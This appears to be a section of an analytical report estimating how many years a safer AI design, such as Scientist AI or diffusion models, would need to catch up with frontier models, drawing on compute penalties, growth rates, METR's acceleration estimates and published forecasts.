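
Matching today's best models is much easier than catching up with the frontier, which keeps advancing. With a penalty of 14 and full compute, matching today's models takes 1.1 years and catching up takes 3.8. A developer whose new design matches last year's best model has not yet caught up.

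Funding matters as much as design, because raising the share of compute from 1 per cent to 100 per cent saves 6.6 years at these rates, the same as cutting the penalty a hundredfold. A rich backer can also provide the compute almost at once, but nobody can buy a smaller penalty on demand.

The result is most sensitive to the ratio h/g. If the newcomer grew sevenfold a year instead of twelvefold, a design with a penalty of 14 and full compute would need 17 years to reach parity, rather than 3.8.

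Parity only requires staying within about half a year of the frontier. At sixfold growth per year, half a year is a factor of about 2.4. With full compute, an architecture with a penalty of 2 is therefore already at parity, and a penalty of 14 takes 2.5 years to overcome.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Earlier progress looks slower. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their estimate covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect gains from post-training.

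Training compute is also growing, at a rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite as slightly more than fourfold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, this would make the frontier's effective compute grow about 25-fold a year.

Recent evidence suggests that training compute now matters less. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).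 A commenter there replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

This helps newcomers because it lowers the price of a full share. If a developer gets 40 per cent of an H100 chip's top speed and pays $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $210 million. A 14-fold compute penalty would raise the cost of the same result to about $3 billion. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, and experiments are expensive. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it to test ideas, produce synthetic training data and run reinforcement learning.

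The faster the frontier grows, the less time a given penalty amounts to. A penalty of 14 equals a lag of 1.5 years when the frontier grows sixfold a year, but only about 10 months when it grows 25-fold. The newcomer would have to match that growth to keep the lag from widening.

### What a newcomer inherits

Challengers also benefit from much of the frontier's progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

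The two gains were also largely independent. The sum of an effect for the text and an effect for the recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so the better text seldom required a particular recipe. Patel and Han's recipes were all for transformers, but the result suggests that a different network could also use much of the improvement in text.

A 3.7-fold gain over six years is only about 24 per cent a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure, about 30 per cent a year, for improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer. A newcomer that inherited everything else would therefore gain on the frontier if it improved its own design by more than about 30 per cent a year.

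In practice it would inherit less than that. Frontier companies keep their best data and reinforcement-learning methods secret. Patel and Han also warn that better text may matter less for large models, and that many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their small experiments could not measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A newcomer that could do only the smaller run would see little reason to adopt mixture-of-experts.

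Diffusion language models give some idea of how fast a new architecture can reduce its penalty. Between 2023 and 2026, the measured penalty of continuous diffusion fell about 1.5-fold a year, partly because the measurements changed. From 2024 to 2026, the penalty of plain masked diffusion fell only 1.1-fold a year, or 2.3-fold if models that write in blocks of four tokens count as the same design. An h/g of 2 is therefore optimistic, and 1.5 is easier to defend. At 1.5, eliminating a penalty of 14 takes 6.5 years, and getting within half a year of the frontier takes 4.3.

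These estimates assume that the penalty is the same at every scale. The LSTM's penalty would grow by about 75 per cent a year if frontier compute kept quadrupling. If a safer design's penalty grew that fast, an h/g of 2 would fall to 1.14, and the time to reach parity from a penalty of 14 would rise from 3.8 years to 20.

### What the formula leaves out

Most measured penalties are based on comparisons of pretraining loss, which is a poor guide to a model's ability after reinforcement learning. 机器之心 cites figures from Kaplan's post that use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

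These figures help estimate how much a design such as Scientist AI loses because it cannot use ordinary reinforcement learning. Claude models rose from 130 points in June 2024 to 174.6 in August 2026, about 21 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year of progress. Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since o3, so the loss would probably be larger now.

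For diffusion models, the same problem may make the penalty look too high. Kaplan objects to using loss as a common yardstick partly because a developer could train with another objective, such as text diffusion, and get a worse-looking loss without a weaker final model. 机器之心 also cites an analysis in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the company's scores on the capabilities index. If the relation between loss and ability can shift this much within one company, a penalty of 14 measured by loss could be 5 or 50 measured by ability.

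The formula also starts from a working design, so it excludes the time LawZero needs to finish Scientist AI's training objective and the time somebody would need to write a specification of good behaviour for a general assistant. More compute would not necessarily shorten either.

### How closely followers can follow

Developers who use the same paradigm as the leaders still lag behind them, and the best open-weight models are three to four months behind. A new design could hardly do better, because its developers would likewise have to discover what the leaders have changed and then train their own model. When the formula gives only a few months, as it does for a penalty of 2, a lag of three to four months is more realistic.

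Those lags are between released models, and Kaplan's figures show how much further ahead the unreleased ones are. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on AECI in November 2026, 6.9 points more than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Its internal models had gained 10.5 points since August, so a 6.9-point lead is about two months of progress at that rate. A follower four months behind the released models is therefore about six months behind the strongest unreleased ones.

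The leaders are close to each other. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, roughly what an internal Anthropic model had scored in August. The comparison favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the set-up customers get. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model.

### When AI does the research

Both growth rates could change if AI systems do more of the work. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

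Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on AECI were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models.

If AI doubled everyone's pace, all the catch-up times would halve. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factors in the formula, so g goes from 6 to 36 and h from 12 to 144. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 4, and a penalty of 14 takes 1.9 years to close instead of 3.8. But if only the frontier's pace doubled, g would be 36 and h still 12, and the newcomer would never catch up. Even a 1.3-fold speedup, METR's low figure, would lengthen the catch-up time from 3.8 years to about 17 if it applied only to the frontier.

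Who benefits from the acceleration depends on its cause, and people disagree about that. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it. If so, a newcomer could also speed up its own work by renting the same models, although the companies' own researchers get the strongest ones first.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which

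software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective labour of two developers, both progress 2.1 times as fast as before. If one of them also quadruples its research compute, it progresses four times as fast as before. A developer with as much labour as a frontier company but a hundredth of its research compute progresses at about an eighth of its speed. On this model, AI researchers would help a nonprofit less than they help the companies it is trying to catch.

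nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, suspects a third cause. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The second speed-up could simply be the first one arriving late at another company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this, since it attributes the acceleration in three of four measures of ability to reasoning models. Diffusion models and hybrids could get the same one-off gain, but Scientist AI would have to do without it.

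AI will probably help a newcomer more with tasks that have a clear test of success, which it is already good at. For a safer design, these include writing fast software for an unusual layer, labelling text, tuning and formal proofs. AI will probably help less with finding the ideas that some safer designs still lack, because success is harder to test. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

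### A slower frontier

A challenger might also catch up if the leaders wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

If the whole frontier paused for six weeks while a newcomer kept growing twelvefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.08 if the frontier kept moving. At the usual rates, that would bring parity forward by three to four months. This assumes that the newcomer's progress doesn't depend on the frontier's. If its twelvefold growth consists of sixfold progress inherited from the leaders and a twofold improvement of its own, the pause would also stop the inherited progress and would not bring parity forward.

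The actual delay is far smaller than a general pause because it affects one stage of training at one company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even with no inheritance, that would bring parity forward by about a week.

Lasting limits would matter more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each company cross them only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for them. A limit on loss would let a diffusion model keep training after a standard model of equal ability had reached the limit, because a diffusion model's loss makes it look less capable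 than it is.

### Two published forecasts

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, forecasts the next paradigm with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The arithmetic follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a paradigm's life. If the paradigm is a years old, the probability that it ends within t more years is

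t / (a + t)

This is one half when t equals a, and one quarter when t is a third of a. The transformer is nine years old, so the median is nine more years and the 25 per cent point is three. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years old, so its median is 16 more years and its 25 per cent point is about five. He therefore thinks that even somebody who believes AI needs another change of that size should allow a 25 per cent chance of it within three to five years. The same formula gives the transformer a 25 per cent chance of lasting at least another 27 years.

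Alexander anticipates the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that the number of researchers has usually grown enough to keep the gaps between discoveries about constant, and that AI researchers will add to that number, so he treats the rule as an upper bound. His choice of starting date is weaker, because his own list of landmarks also includes long chains of reasoning, from 2024, and counting from then would give a median of two years.

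The forecast is for the arrival of any new paradigm, whether or not it is safer. If one new paradigm in four were safer, the 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three years would mean about a 6 per cent chance of a safer one. The safer design would then need more time to catch up with the frontier.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects a much more abrupt change. He thinks language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. Once a design with that core does anything impressive, he expects it to become superintelligent after only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, done over 0 to 2 years. He guesses that training it would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, k in the formula would be far below 1, and the new design would overtake the frontier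 as soon as it worked.

He thinks most of the work comes before that point, while language models are still better at everything the new design can do. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years excludes that period, so it doesn't conflict with a catch-up time of decades.

Critics reply that a weak version of any new paradigm will come first, that developers will combine it with language models, and that it will at first need enormous amounts of compute. They point out that one could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet turning that core into today's systems took years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill. One critic estimates that an AlphaZero-type Go program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. At sixfold annual growth, that is two to three years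 of progress, though a company with idle chips could supply the compute sooner. Byrnes answers that such a slow transition would require a lasting bottleneck, and that he cannot see one.

The historical cases partly fit his picture. Convolutional networks were marginal for two decades and then took over within two years. But none of the safer designs now under development resembles what he describes, since every penalty measured for them so far is well above 1. He also expects his new paradigm to be harder to align than language models, and hopes that researchers will not find it soon. If he is right, the frontier could have moved to something else by the time a safer design caught up with the transformer.

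### Ranges for each depth of change

The ranges below are rough calculations from the formula and the historical cases, not forecasts with known odds. No published study gives them. Each range covers the time from the first working demonstration to coming within six months of the frontier. Where the formula applies, the frontier grows sixfold a year and the newcomer grows 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

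| Change | Penalty | Share of frontier compute | Years to parity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objective | 2 to 14 | Full | 1 to 5 | Formula, with a minimum of one year |
| New objective | 2 to 14 | 1 per cent | 6 to 16 | Formula |
| New architecture, cheap to train | About 1 or less | Full | 1 to 5 | Transformers and hybrids |
| New architecture, costly to train | 100 to 1,000 | Full | 5 to 15 | Formula |
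| New paradigm | Unknown | Unknown | 8 to 23 | Statistical translation and convolutional networks |

Even if the penalty is small, the estimate is at least one year, to allow time for a full-scale training run and post-training. For a new paradigm, the lower end is half the 17 years of statistical translation, assuming AI doubles the pace of research, and the upper end is the 23 years that convolutional networks took. A paradigm that can use existing data, tests and chips could catch up faster, as neural translation did after 2014.

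In every row, the newcomer has to improve faster than the frontier for years. If it only keeps pace, the gap never closes, and the historical record does not guarantee that a safer design will improve faster.

Diffusion models offer a rough check on these estimates. They were first demonstrated five years ago, and with full compute they should have caught up by now. They haven't, but nobody has announced a diffusion model trained from scratch on close to a frontier budget. The second row is therefore the fairer test, and it suggests they would catch up between 2027 and 2037.

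Nobody has measured Scientist AI's penalty, but it belongs in the first row if the penalty is 14 or less. If a demonstration follows within the year or two that Bengio expected in April 2026, and a backer funds full-scale training soon afterwards, parity would come between 2028 and 2033. The ban on rewarding consequences could add a year or more, unless LawZero finds another way to teach the skills that other developers get from reinforcement learning. For a guaranteed safe general assistant, even the widest range in the table would be a guess, because the count starts with a demonstration and nobody yet knows how to write the specification for such an assistant.
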